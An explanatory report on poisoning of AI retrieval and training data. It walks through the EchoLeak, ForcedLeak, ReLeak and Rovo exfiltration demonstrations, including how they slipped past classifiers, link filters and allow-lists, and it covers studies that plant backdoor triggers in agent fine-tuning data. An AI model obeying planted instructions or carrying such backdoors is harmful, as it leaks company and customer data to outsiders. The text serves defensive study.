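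Tests can overstate how well defences work. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations and confirmed that eight used planted passages containing the target question word for word. A filter can score well on such a test by picking out the repeated question. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the search still returned 93% of them, but the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19% to 76%. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector based on search scores that stopped 59 of 60 otherwise successful attacks using one planted passage, but none using five.

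### The Ask Astro audit

In 2024, Trail of Bits audited Ask Astro, a support chatbot for users of Astronomer, a tool for managing data-processing jobs in Apache Airflow. The auditors chose it partly because it was well built and served as a reference design, so other developers were likely to copy it.

Ask Astro's corpus combined official documentation and the company's blog with user-submitted code, GitHub issues (public bug reports with comments) and threads from the programming forum Stack Overflow. When a user asked a question, one model reworded it in two more ways and the database found similar documents. A reranker ordered them, another model discarded irrelevant ones, and a final model wrote the answer. Each selection step assessed relevance. Ask Astro skipped Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or less, but otherwise gave community posts the same authority as the official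 documentation.

Trail of Bits reported four problems:

| Problem | Severity | Possible result | Response recorded in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted posts stay in the database | High | False or malicious answers that are hard to detect | No fix |
| Commenters can hide or forge GitHub threads | Low | False answers that seem to come from official sources | Ask Astro's developers fixed the code |
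| The database's client library mishandles some quotation marks | Medium | Leaks of private documents held in the same database | The library's developers fixed the code |
| Users can make the rewording model produce too much text | Low | High costs or an outage | No fix, but Astronomer limits request rates in production |

The high-severity problem allowed front-running. Someone could use several fake accounts to plant a whole discussion and delete it before the forum's moderators saw it. Trail of Bits attributed the missing deletion check mainly to Ask Astro being a reference design, since such projects often leave out the moderation a business would need.

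Two bugs made the forged threads possible. To remove boilerplate from an issue, the software deleted everything between two set phrases. If a thread contained that boilerplate, a later commenter could repeat the closing phrase and make the software delete the comments in between. The software also joined the title, date, author and comments into a single string under plain headings. A commenter who typed the same headings could create what looked like a separate thread, with any author's name on it.

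A developer might have the chatbot prefer statements by Astronomer's staff, but it would then also prefer statements forged in their names. Trail of Bits rated this problem low, although Kumar and Chopra's results suggest that a false attribution can change many answers. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes the general form of the attack, in which someone hides a false document inside a genuine entry and may choose the false document's title, author and date. Monitoring tools can miss this document, and nobody can delete it directly.

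Trail of Bits advises developers to delete a document from the database promptly when a moderator removes the original. It says developers also need people to review the database continually, because a forum's moderators may not share the aims of the chatbot's developers. The audit describes what attackers could do but reports no actual attack on Ask Astro.

### Trusted text that acts as an instruction

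Retrieved text can also cause trouble when its author is trustworthy and nobody has planted anything. *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications* (Willison, 2024) describes a demonstration chatbot that another developer built on the documentation for LLM, Willison's command-line program for using language models. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as "a witty gerbil" and compared life to finding the perfect snack. The release notes for LLM 0.4 contained an example command that told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil, followed by a question about snacks.

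An embedding search ranks every passage and returns the top few, even if none of them match well, whereas a keyword search can return nothing. The documentation didn't discuss the meaning of life, so the closest match was the gerbil example. The software pasted it into the prompt, where the model had no reliable way to tell an example from an instruction.

These release notes would get the highest level on the three-level scale used for the refund example, because the program's author wrote them and nobody had tampered with them. They had integrity as documentation, but Willison never meant them as instructions for a chatbot, and a correct label with his name would not have made that clear. A minimum search score might have kept the gerbil example out of an answer about the meaning of life, but it wouldn't help when a user asks how to continue a conversation in LLM, because the example is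 then the right passage to retrieve.

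## Incidents in workplace assistants

A planted passage can expose confidential data, as well as change an answer, if the assistant that reads it has access to that data. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce's Agentforce and similar products search an employee's email, documents or customer records, and some can also load web addresses, save files or run code. Since 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that a stranger's text could make such an assistant send a company's data to an outside server. The cases below are all demonstrations of flaws, and none is a known theft.

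Reports of such flaws often give a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

### EchoLeak: a stranger's email among company files

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported a flaw in Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) to Microsoft. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak.

Only a company's employees can use its Copilot. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant passages to the model's input. Ravia (2025) points out in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that this search exposes Copilot to outsiders, because anyone can send an employee an email. Limiting Copilot's use to employees therefore doesn't control who writes the text it reads.

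The attack starts with a stranger's email, which the company's mail system accepts and stores. Later an employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with company files. Ravia calls the attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

The sender can't know what the employee will ask, and an email on one subject matches few questions. Aim Labs considered sending many slightly scrambled copies of the same text. In a test with an OpenAI embedding program, scrambling cut the similarity between a text and its copy to as little as 0.7, lower than the similarity between greeting cards and the philosophy of science. The copies could therefore match a wide range of questions, and the model could probably still read them. But the researchers didn't know which embedding program Copilot used, so they wrote one long email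 that repeated its instructions under headings for different staff matters, such as onboarding and leave of absence. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

Once the email and the files were in the same input, the model followed the stranger's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information and put it in a web address. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model draw on trusted data without the user's explicit consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, because the stranger had no access to the files but reached them through Copilot, which had the employee's access.

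Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming text | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | It didn't recognise a less common notation for links and images |
| A list of sites from which the browser may load images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address |
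| References to the sources of an answer | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

The list of image sites matters because browsers load images automatically. If an image's address contains stolen data, the request for the image delivers the data to whoever runs the server. The browser would have refused to contact the attacker's server directly, but it accepted the Teams address, and the Teams service, which Microsoft controlled, then passed the request to the destination the attacker had chosen. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

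An answer's references show the reader where its information came from. In EchoLeak, the text of an outsider's email determined whether the references would include that email. Software that listed every retrieved passage without involving the model would still have shown the email.

Ravia describes the attack as a complete compromise of Copilot's data integrity, but the stored data was intact by Shirey's definition. The mailbox held the email exactly as the stranger had sent it, and nobody had altered the files, so an audit of unauthorised changes would have found nothing wrong.

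### What the EchoLeak fix changed

*EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025) of George Washington University, reports that Microsoft began fixing the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in April 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives Aim Security's severity score of 9.3. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users needed to take no further action.

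Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. They say it also began removing embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside content.

The options distinguish between authors, because an email that Copilot leaves out can't give it instructions. But they apply only in certain contexts, and Copilot may miss relevant information when they are on. Removing links and images from outside senders' emails changes only the formatting, and the senders' words still go into the same input as the company's files.

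Reddy and Gujral recommend a stricter separation, in which outside emails never appear inline with internal documents and the user's question, and outside text is marked so that the model treats it as having no authority. Such marks would preserve the distinction between authors until the text reaches the model, but the model would still have to act on that distinction, and the experiments with source notes give little assurance that it would.

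Biba's low-water mark would not have stopped the leak either. On the three-level scale, the email has level 0, and Copilot would drop to that level after reading it. The rule would then prevent Copilot from editing the finance manual, but not from writing to the attacker's server, which also has level 0. Stopping the leak requires a confidentiality rule as well, such as one that blocks all outside requests once a program has read internal files.

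Limiting Copilot's privileges to those of the email's author would also stop the leak, but Copilot could no longer use the internal price list to answer a supplier's email.

Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already known from a dozen products. Willison calls the combination that makes the attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Vendors have reason to start by blocking the ways to send data out, because an assistant that can't read private data or incoming messages is of little use in an office.

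### ForcedLeak: a public form and a lapsed domain

Salesforce makes software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets companies build AI agents that work with those records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company create a public web form for potential customers. Outsiders, such as conference attendees, fill in the form, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Salesforce stores each submission as a record called a lead.

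Noma Security discovered and reported the ForcedLeak flaw on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), it had a severity score of 9.4 and affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

A stranger can enter about 42,000 characters in the form's description field, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is roughly 7,000 words. In Noma's demonstration, the field contained instructions for an AI agent, which Salesforce stored as customer data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then carried out both the employee's request and the stranger's instructions, according to Information Security Buzz. It collected the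 email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL.

A lead is much like a ticket in the support archive, and its origin is harder to see than an email's. An employee can at least see that an email came from an unfamiliar address, but the stranger who submitted a lead usually typed the name on it too.

Salesforce also had a list of sites from which the browser could load images. Willison (2025) pointed out in a post on ForcedLeak that the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma's researchers registered the domain and could then receive the data. The approval applied to the domain name, regardless of who held it, much as programs kept requesting models under abandoned names on Hugging Face. ForcedLeak therefore depended on two mistakes about control. Agentforce treated a stranger's text as part of the company's records, and the browser could load images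 from a domain that was approved before its new owner registered it.

By 8 September, six weeks after the report, Salesforce had re-secured the expired domain and enforced a list of trusted web addresses for Agentforce and its Einstein AI products. Noma's findings became public on 25 September. A Salesforce spokesperson told Hackread (*ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*) that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses and that prompt injection remains "a complex and evolving area".

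Both changes block the route by which data left, but neither shows an agent which parts of a lead came from a stranger. A planted instruction could still affect an agent's work inside the company, for example by making it describe a worthless lead as urgent. The list of trusted addresses also stays safe only as long as somebody checks who owns each domain.

Press accounts describe thefts that ForcedLeak could have made possible but don't report that any happened. Hackread passes on advice to audit all existing leads for unusual submissions, which is sensible because the patches don't remove text that someone planted earlier. A company may have years of submissions to check, and most will be harmless.

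### ReLeak: three more ways out of Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published three new attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began like the 2025 attack, with an outsider's email that sat unread in an employee's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it to answer an ordinary work question and followed the instructions in it.

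*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection blocked none of the three. Since EchoLeak, Copilot had also gained new abilities that gave an attacker more ways to get data out.

| Flaw | How the data left | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot's code interpreter ran a program that sent the data directly to an outside server | 17 September 2026 |
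| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background processing accessed the link | 11 November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124115 | The browser loaded an image through Microsoft's Bing service, which passed the data on | 15 November 2026 |

The code interpreter runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, explains that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox. With the saved documents, data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, whether or not the employee opened the file, so an employee who watched every answer closely would still have missed it.

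Bing was already on the list of Copilot's permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Another attack, SearchLeak, sent data through Bing earlier in 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, SearchLeak's instructions came from a link that the victim clicked rather than from stored text, so it isn't a case of the ownership error. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, but the Bing route that needed no click stayed open until 15 November.

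ReLeak is the best available evidence that the EchoLeak fix did not restore the distinction between authors, because Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email more than a year later. Cato attributes this to Copilot's inability to reliably tell untrusted content from legitimate instructions.

The dates suggest that the first 2026 fix didn't restore the distinction either. Cato had reported all three flaws by 20 August. If the September fix had stopped Copilot from obeying outsiders' emails, the attacks through documents and Bing should have failed from then on, and Microsoft would have had less reason to fix them separately in November. The November fixes may have gone further, but Faisal links each to a particular route out.

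Closing routes one at a time may also become harder to sustain. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers found the flaws using AI agents, which they directed to devise tests, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. An attacker could use the same method, and so could Microsoft before it releases a new feature.

Antipov gives a severity score of 8.6 for the code-interpreter flaw, revised from 7.4, and no confirmed scores for the other two flaws. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published.

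### Rovo: a file the user uploads

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrates an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent that works across Jira, a task tracker, and Confluence, an internal wiki. A user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo adds the contents of tickets and wiki pages to an attacker's web address and opens it, so the data appears in the attacker's server logs. If the user reopens the chat later, they see the suggested ticket changes and no sign of the theft.

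An organisation could switch off web search for Rovo, but the attack still worked because the setting left Rovo with the tool that opens web addresses. An administrator who relied on the setting's name would have overestimated what it blocked.

The demonstration is only indirect evidence of the ownership error. In PromptArmor's scenario, the user finds a file online and uploads it, so the planted text doesn't come from a data store that the company already trusted. PromptArmor says that the attack doesn't depend on the source and lists support tickets as another possibility. A planted ticket would be an exact example of the ownership error.

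PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but didn't respond to their later messages. More than two months after the report, PromptArmor published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable.

### How the cases compare

In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and ReLeak, an outsider's text was already in a company-controlled store when an employee asked a question:

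| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write the text | Anyone with an employee's email address | Anyone who found the web form | Anyone with an employee's email address |
| Where the company kept it | Mailbox | Customer database | Mailbox |
| What led the assistant to read it | An ordinary work question | A question about a lead | An ordinary work question |
| Way out | A Microsoft Teams service | A lapsed domain on an approved list | Bing, saved documents or the code interpreter |
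| Report to the vendor | January 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 29 July to 20 August 2026 |
| Fix | May 2025 | By 8 September 2025 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |
| Severity score | 9.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 for the code interpreter, others unconfirmed |
| Known exploitation | None, according to Microsoft | None reported | None known to Cato |
| Did the fix separate authors? | Partly, through reported options for some contexts | No, it restricted where output could go | Apparently not in September, unclear for November |

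Almost all of this evidence comes from firms that sell protection against such attacks. Ravia's account of EchoLeak ends by promoting a product that could supposedly protect all AI agents and retrieval systems. SecurityWeek mentions that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its AI agent security platform, and Cato also sells AI security products. These firms benefit when a flaw looks severe and widespread. They also choose what to publish, and a report that an assistant resisted every attack would do little to help them sell their products.

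Microsoft and Salesforce fixed the flaws, so there is little doubt that they were real. It is less clear how easily an attacker could have used them. The accounts of EchoLeak and ForcedLeak don't report how often the attacks worked, so nobody can compare their success rates with those from corpus-poisoning experiments. A researcher can disclose a flaw after one success in a test account, but a thief may need the attack to work on a particular employee's mailbox.

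Independent commentary adds less than its volume suggests. Reddy and Gujral don't sell a competing product, but their description of EchoLeak relies on Aim Labs for nearly every step. News reports can also make a demonstration sound like a crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that aims to steal data from victims, although Cato knew of no victims.

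Vendors, by contrast, have an incentive to play down the harm. Microsoft is probably in the best position to look for past exploitation of EchoLeak, because the stolen data would have passed through its own servers. A customer would find that check difficult to repeat, because Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email and the browser's request would have gone to a Microsoft address, like thousands of others that day.

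## Fine-tuning datasets: bought, downloaded and self-collected

Planted fine-tuning examples are harder to undo than an outsider's email that misleads an assistant. Deleting the email removes the cause, but training on an example changes the model's parameters, and deleting the example afterwards doesn't change them back. A developer who finds planted examples has to retrain from an earlier version or hope that further training will override them.

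Some researchers nevertheless treat this data as safe. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write that data for post-training (fine-tuning and the other stages after pretraining) is "usually privately curated and safe". The assumption suits their experiment, which needed clean later stages to isolate the effect of poisoned web text. As a description of practice, it mistakes ownership for trustworthiness, because someone else may have written the data that an organisation privately selects and stores.

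### Three sources of training examples

Suppose the router company wants to fine-tune an agent that looks up orders and browses suppliers' websites. It needs traces, which are records of an agent at work. A trace alternates between observations, such as a web page or a reply from a database, and the actions the agent took in response. The company could get traces from three sources:

| Source | Who runs the collection | Who writes the text in the traces |
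|---|---|---|
| A vendor | The vendor | The vendor's staff, contractors and models, and the authors of any pages they used |
| A public hub such as Hugging Face | The uploader | Anyone whose text the uploader copied or generated |
| The company's own agents | The company | The company's model for the actions, outsiders for many of the observations |

The company has the most control over the traces its own agents record. It chose the tasks, ran the model and stored the files, and it could tell from its logs if anyone had altered them. But the agents also read web pages written by strangers. On the three-level scale from the refund example, a company program has level 1 and a stranger's page has level 0. The trace therefore has level 0 by the minimum rule, though a developer who judged it by the folder it is stored in would give it level 1.

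The way fine-tuning works makes the stranger's part harder to notice. In conventional supervised fine-tuning, as Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, explain, the model learns to reproduce only the agent's turns, and everything else serves as context. With observations o and actions a, training minimises

L = −Σ log p(a_i | o_1, a_1, …, o_i),

where p is the probability that the model gives to a recorded action after everything that came before it. The student, as researchers call the model in training, never learns to write the stranger's page. It learns to do what the company's own agent did after reading the page. If the page induced the agent to send a customer's address to an unknown server, the student practises sending it, and the only text it imitates came from company software.

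### Planted traces in supplied data

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested attacks at three points in this process. The attacker plants traces in the training data, publishes a model that already has a backdoor, or plants text where a recording agent will read it. The researchers, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, wanted to implant a backdoor with a trigger t. They write the agent's resulting behaviour as

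π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t, and π*(o) otherwise,

where π is the agent's rule for choosing an action after observation o, π* is the honest version and π† the malicious one. In every test, the malicious action was to send the user's data or current goal to the attacker's server.

The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools that look up and change orders, and the main test has 115 retail tasks. In WebArena, an agent works through websites, and they used a version with 165 tasks. They used Qwen-2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters on τ-Bench, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion and Meta's Llama-3.1 with 8 billion on WebArena.

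For the first attack, Boisvert and colleagues acted as a dishonest data provider. Their clean τ-Bench data consisted of 4,000 samples from sessions in which a larger Qwen model completed a task for a customer played by GPT-4o. In the poisoned samples, a customer record ended with a routine privacy notice that mentioned data protection law and gave a reference number. The recorded agent responded by sending the record to an outside address and then finished the customer's order. For WebArena, they started from 45,000 recorded steps in a public dataset and hid a short, harmless-looking text in page code that browsers don't display.

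| Benchmark | Planted samples | Share | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.02% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.13% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Just above zero |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

On τ-Bench, 20 more samples took the attack from almost no effect to almost complete success. A threshold this sharp probably varies with the model and the trigger. With 200 planted samples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but over 99% of the time on the larger versions, with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

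Triggers that read like ordinary prose worked better than strings of random identifiers. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned and 100-token triggers, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with the prose trigger and 8.4% with the random string. This helps the attacker, because a reviewer is more likely to question a meaningless string than a sentence about privacy or accessibility.

### Models that arrive with a backdoor

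A company that downloads a fine-tuned model inherits the effects of data it may never see. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* gives the example of a product manager who asks the company's agent, built by fine-tuning a downloaded model, to draft a confidential strategy memo. During its research, the agent opens a technology blog containing a paragraph about web accessibility that an attacker had earlier paired with a malicious command. A signature on the download would confirm who published the model but couldn't rule out a backdoor.

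Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues took a τ-Bench model trained with 50% poisoned data and fine-tuned it on up to 5,000 clean samples, mostly general examples of tool use. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. On WebArena, they trained a model with 25% poisoned data, then on a clean version of the same dataset, and the attack's success rate stayed at 100%. These are high proportions of poisoned data, however, and a backdoor from 100 poisoned samples might disappear sooner.

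They also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning and flags inputs that activate the changes unusually strongly. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. It needs a sample of normal activity for comparison, and the available samples didn't resemble the test tasks closely enough.

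Microsoft researchers have examined the same risk for coding agents, which read files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. Three of the post's five named authors also worked on Kerkoporta, a study by Microsoft and Northeastern University that appeared the same month.

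In Kerkoporta, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it with a plausible claim that it performs better. A user connects it to a harness, the program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. When the agent later opens a file containing the trigger, the model issues a command that the harness runs like any other. Syros and colleagues tested one command that deleted the user's working files, one that reported every later shell command to the attacker, and one that opened a connection through which the attacker could control the machine.

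The researchers used about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks and Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. For every poisoned session, they added a matching session without the trigger or the command, which taught the model to react to the trigger and not to its surroundings. They then inserted the trigger into five well-known code repositories not used in training. When the number of poisoned sessions equalled 25% of the clean ones, the attack succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and command. At 50%, it succeeded in 84% to 95%. In 11 of the 12 combinations they tested, the model never issued the command without the trigger.

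These doses are far larger than the 1% to 2.5% that was enough in Malice in Agentland. An attacker who controls the whole training run has no need to keep the dose small, so Kerkoporta is evidence about downloaded models, but it doesn't establish that a vendor could do the same with a few hundred files in someone else's dataset.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary tasks. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and an automatic check rewards success, raised it to 40.9%. On TerminalBench-Lite, which tests work in a command-line terminal, the retrained model scored 35.6%, above the original 31.0%. The attack's success rate meanwhile rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%. The larger model did not recover on SWE-bench Verified, scoring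 54.3% before the poisoning, 47.4% after it and 47.3% after 22 steps of reinforcement learning. The attack still worked on it 84% of the time.

Boisvert and colleagues had used only supervised fine-tuning. They predicted that reinforcement learning would leave such backdoors in place because it rewards completing tasks, which their backdoored agents still did. The Kerkoporta results support that prediction, although the training ran for only a dozen or two steps.

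A user could notice the Kerkoporta backdoor by reading the model's written reasoning in a session where the trigger appears. The reasoning includes a remark about the trigger before the model issues the command. When Syros and colleagues left these remarks out of the training data, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar repositories dropped to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger.

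One version of the backdoor, though, worked only if the harness offered a particular tool found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. With that tool, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in a different harness called Pi. A company could therefore test the model thoroughly in Pi, miss the backdoor, and then deploy the model in Claude Code.

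### Environment poisoning

In the last of the attacks in Malice in Agentland, the attacker never touches the dataset or the model. The developer lets a capable model, the teacher, perform tasks and trains a smaller student on the recordings. The attacker puts text where the teacher will read it. Boisvert and colleagues write the resulting observation as

o† = (o, t, j),

where o is the ordinary content, t the trigger and j an injected instruction. If the teacher obeys, the recording contains a complete demonstration of the malicious action, which the developer's own software then files with the rest.

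On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to log transactions for compliance. The tool's replies included a request to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. On WebArena, the instruction was in a part of the page that people can't see but agents read.

The WebArena recordings came from an automated process called NNetNav. Copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explored websites in the roles of different users. Every four steps, another copy described a goal that would explain what the explorer had done. A further copy scored whether the session made sense for that goal, and only sessions with high scores went into the dataset. Many poisoned sessions passed both checks. The same kind of model had done every step, and no person had reviewed the sessions along the way.

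The table gives the results. Obedience is the share of tasks in which the student carried out the planted instruction.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Recorded samples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples among them | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Obedience before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Obedience after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
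| Tasks completed before fine-tuning | 22.61% | 0.60% |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 43.77% | 16.27% |

The test used the same injected text that the teacher had seen, so the text served as both trigger and instruction. The experiment shows that training made the students much more likely to follow that injection, but not that a harmless phrase can set off a backdoor, which the experiments with planted traces did show. The figures compare each student before and after fine-tuning, so some of the rise may come from general practice with tools. A student trained on clean recordings would be a better comparison.

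The researchers set the share of poisoned recordings themselves, and how often a real attacker could reach 2.3% is unknown. Agents that roam the whole web would seldom come across a particular attacker's pages. The router company's agents might visit the same dozen supplier portals every day, so a single compromised page could appear in a large share of the recordings. The outcome also depends on the teacher, because a teacher that ignores the instruction produces no demonstration of the attack.

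Agents that learn by methods other than supervised fine-tuning don't necessarily adopt behavior that outsiders plant. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes attempts to corrupt coding agents that rewrite their own tools after working through a benchmark. In one system, planted backdoors had no lasting effect as long as the scoring didn't reward them. When the hidden tests required the backdoor, two other systems worked out why they were failing but didn't turn this into a general habit. A different poisoned benchmark led agents to load configuration files unsafely when a safe method would have worked. Supervised fine-tuning can instill planted behavior without such a reward, because the student model copies whatever the recordings contain.

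### Why task scores gave no warning

A developer who checked the students' task scores would have been pleased. The τ-Bench student completed nearly twice as many tasks as before, and the WebArena student went from completing almost none to about one in six. The improvement was real because most of the recordings were genuine demonstrations of the tasks.

The leak didn't lower the scores because it didn't interfere with the task. If a customer wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle, the benchmark checks whether the agent arranged the exchange, so an agent that sends the customer's address to a stranger before arranging it gets full marks. In the experiments with planted traces, poisoned models scored about as well as models trained on clean data, so even comparing their scores would not have revealed the leak.

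Selecting recordings by success has the same weakness. The clean τ-Bench data contained only sessions in which the agent had completed its task. That rule is a sensible way to collect good examples, but it also admits sessions in which the agent leaks data and then completes the task.

A log of outgoing requests would expose the leak only if the test included the trigger. The developer doesn't know the trigger, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain it.

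### What the screening models caught

Boisvert and colleagues used four guardrail models to screen for poisoned samples before training. Guardrail models are language models trained to flag harmful content. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples the model caught, followed by the share of harmless samples it flagged by mistake.

| Guardrail model | Planted traces, WebArena | Planted traces, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
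|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

In about half of the cells, the model was more likely to flag a harmless sample than a poisoned one. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless τ-Bench samples because customer service conversations contain addresses and card details. The planted traces were especially hard to catch because they contained only a bland notice followed by a tool call, with no instruction to the agent. Sending data to a web address is normal for a business agent, and whether it is a leak depends on what the customer asked for.

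AprielGuard's result on the WebArena recordings is the one real success, with 69.3% of the poisoned samples caught and no false alarms. If n samples are poisoned and the filter catches a share d of them, n × (1 − d) remain:

1,242 × (1 − 0.693) ≈ 381.

Boisvert and colleagues count 372 surviving traces rather than 381 because they round the detection rate up to 70%. They argue that the survivors would still be enough, since 225 planted traces had produced the first successful attacks on WebArena. The rounding doesn't affect this argument, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because the attack had barely begun to work at 225 traces and took 454 to reach 99.1% success. The number of survivors falls between those thresholds, which also come from a different attack with a different trigger. Only retraining a student model on the filtered recordings would show how much AprielGuard helped.

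For τ-Bench, the most sensitive filter was GPT-OSS-Safeguard:

200 × (1 − 0.208) ≈ 158.

That is well above the 100 planted traces that gave 97% success. The number of survivors could be lower, because the researchers counted a detection only if the filter flagged the turn with the planted text. A developer who discards every conversation with an alarm anywhere in it would remove some poisoned ones by accident, along with about 1,900 of the 3,800 clean ones.

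The researchers think the injected instructions also misled some of the guardrail models, which read the same text as the teacher. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught nothing in the environment-poisoning data. But they had caught at most 1% of the planted traces, so the drop is weak evidence for this explanation.

Larger general-purpose models did better in one setting. Boisvert and colleagues had models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family judge agents' actions at run time. GPT-5 mini caught every leak on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions.

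Ordinary code might work better against these particular attacks than any of the models. Every poisoned recording contains a request to the attacker's server, so a script could list the destinations in all recorded actions and hold back any session that includes an unfamiliar destination. An attacker could evade this check by using only approved tools, such as by emailing the data through the company's own mail system, an alternative the researchers mention.

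### Whether a large dataset dilutes planted items

A developer with a very large dataset may expect a few hundred bad examples to get lost among the good ones. This would be right if an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the data. To keep a share ρ of a dataset with N items, an attacker has to plant

n = ρN

items, so a dataset ten times as large would need ten times as many.

In 2023, Wan and colleagues made the model T5 treat chosen phrases as negative by planting as few as 100 examples in the data for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Souly, Rando and colleagues write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that neither this study nor similar ones examined what happens when the amount of clean data changes.

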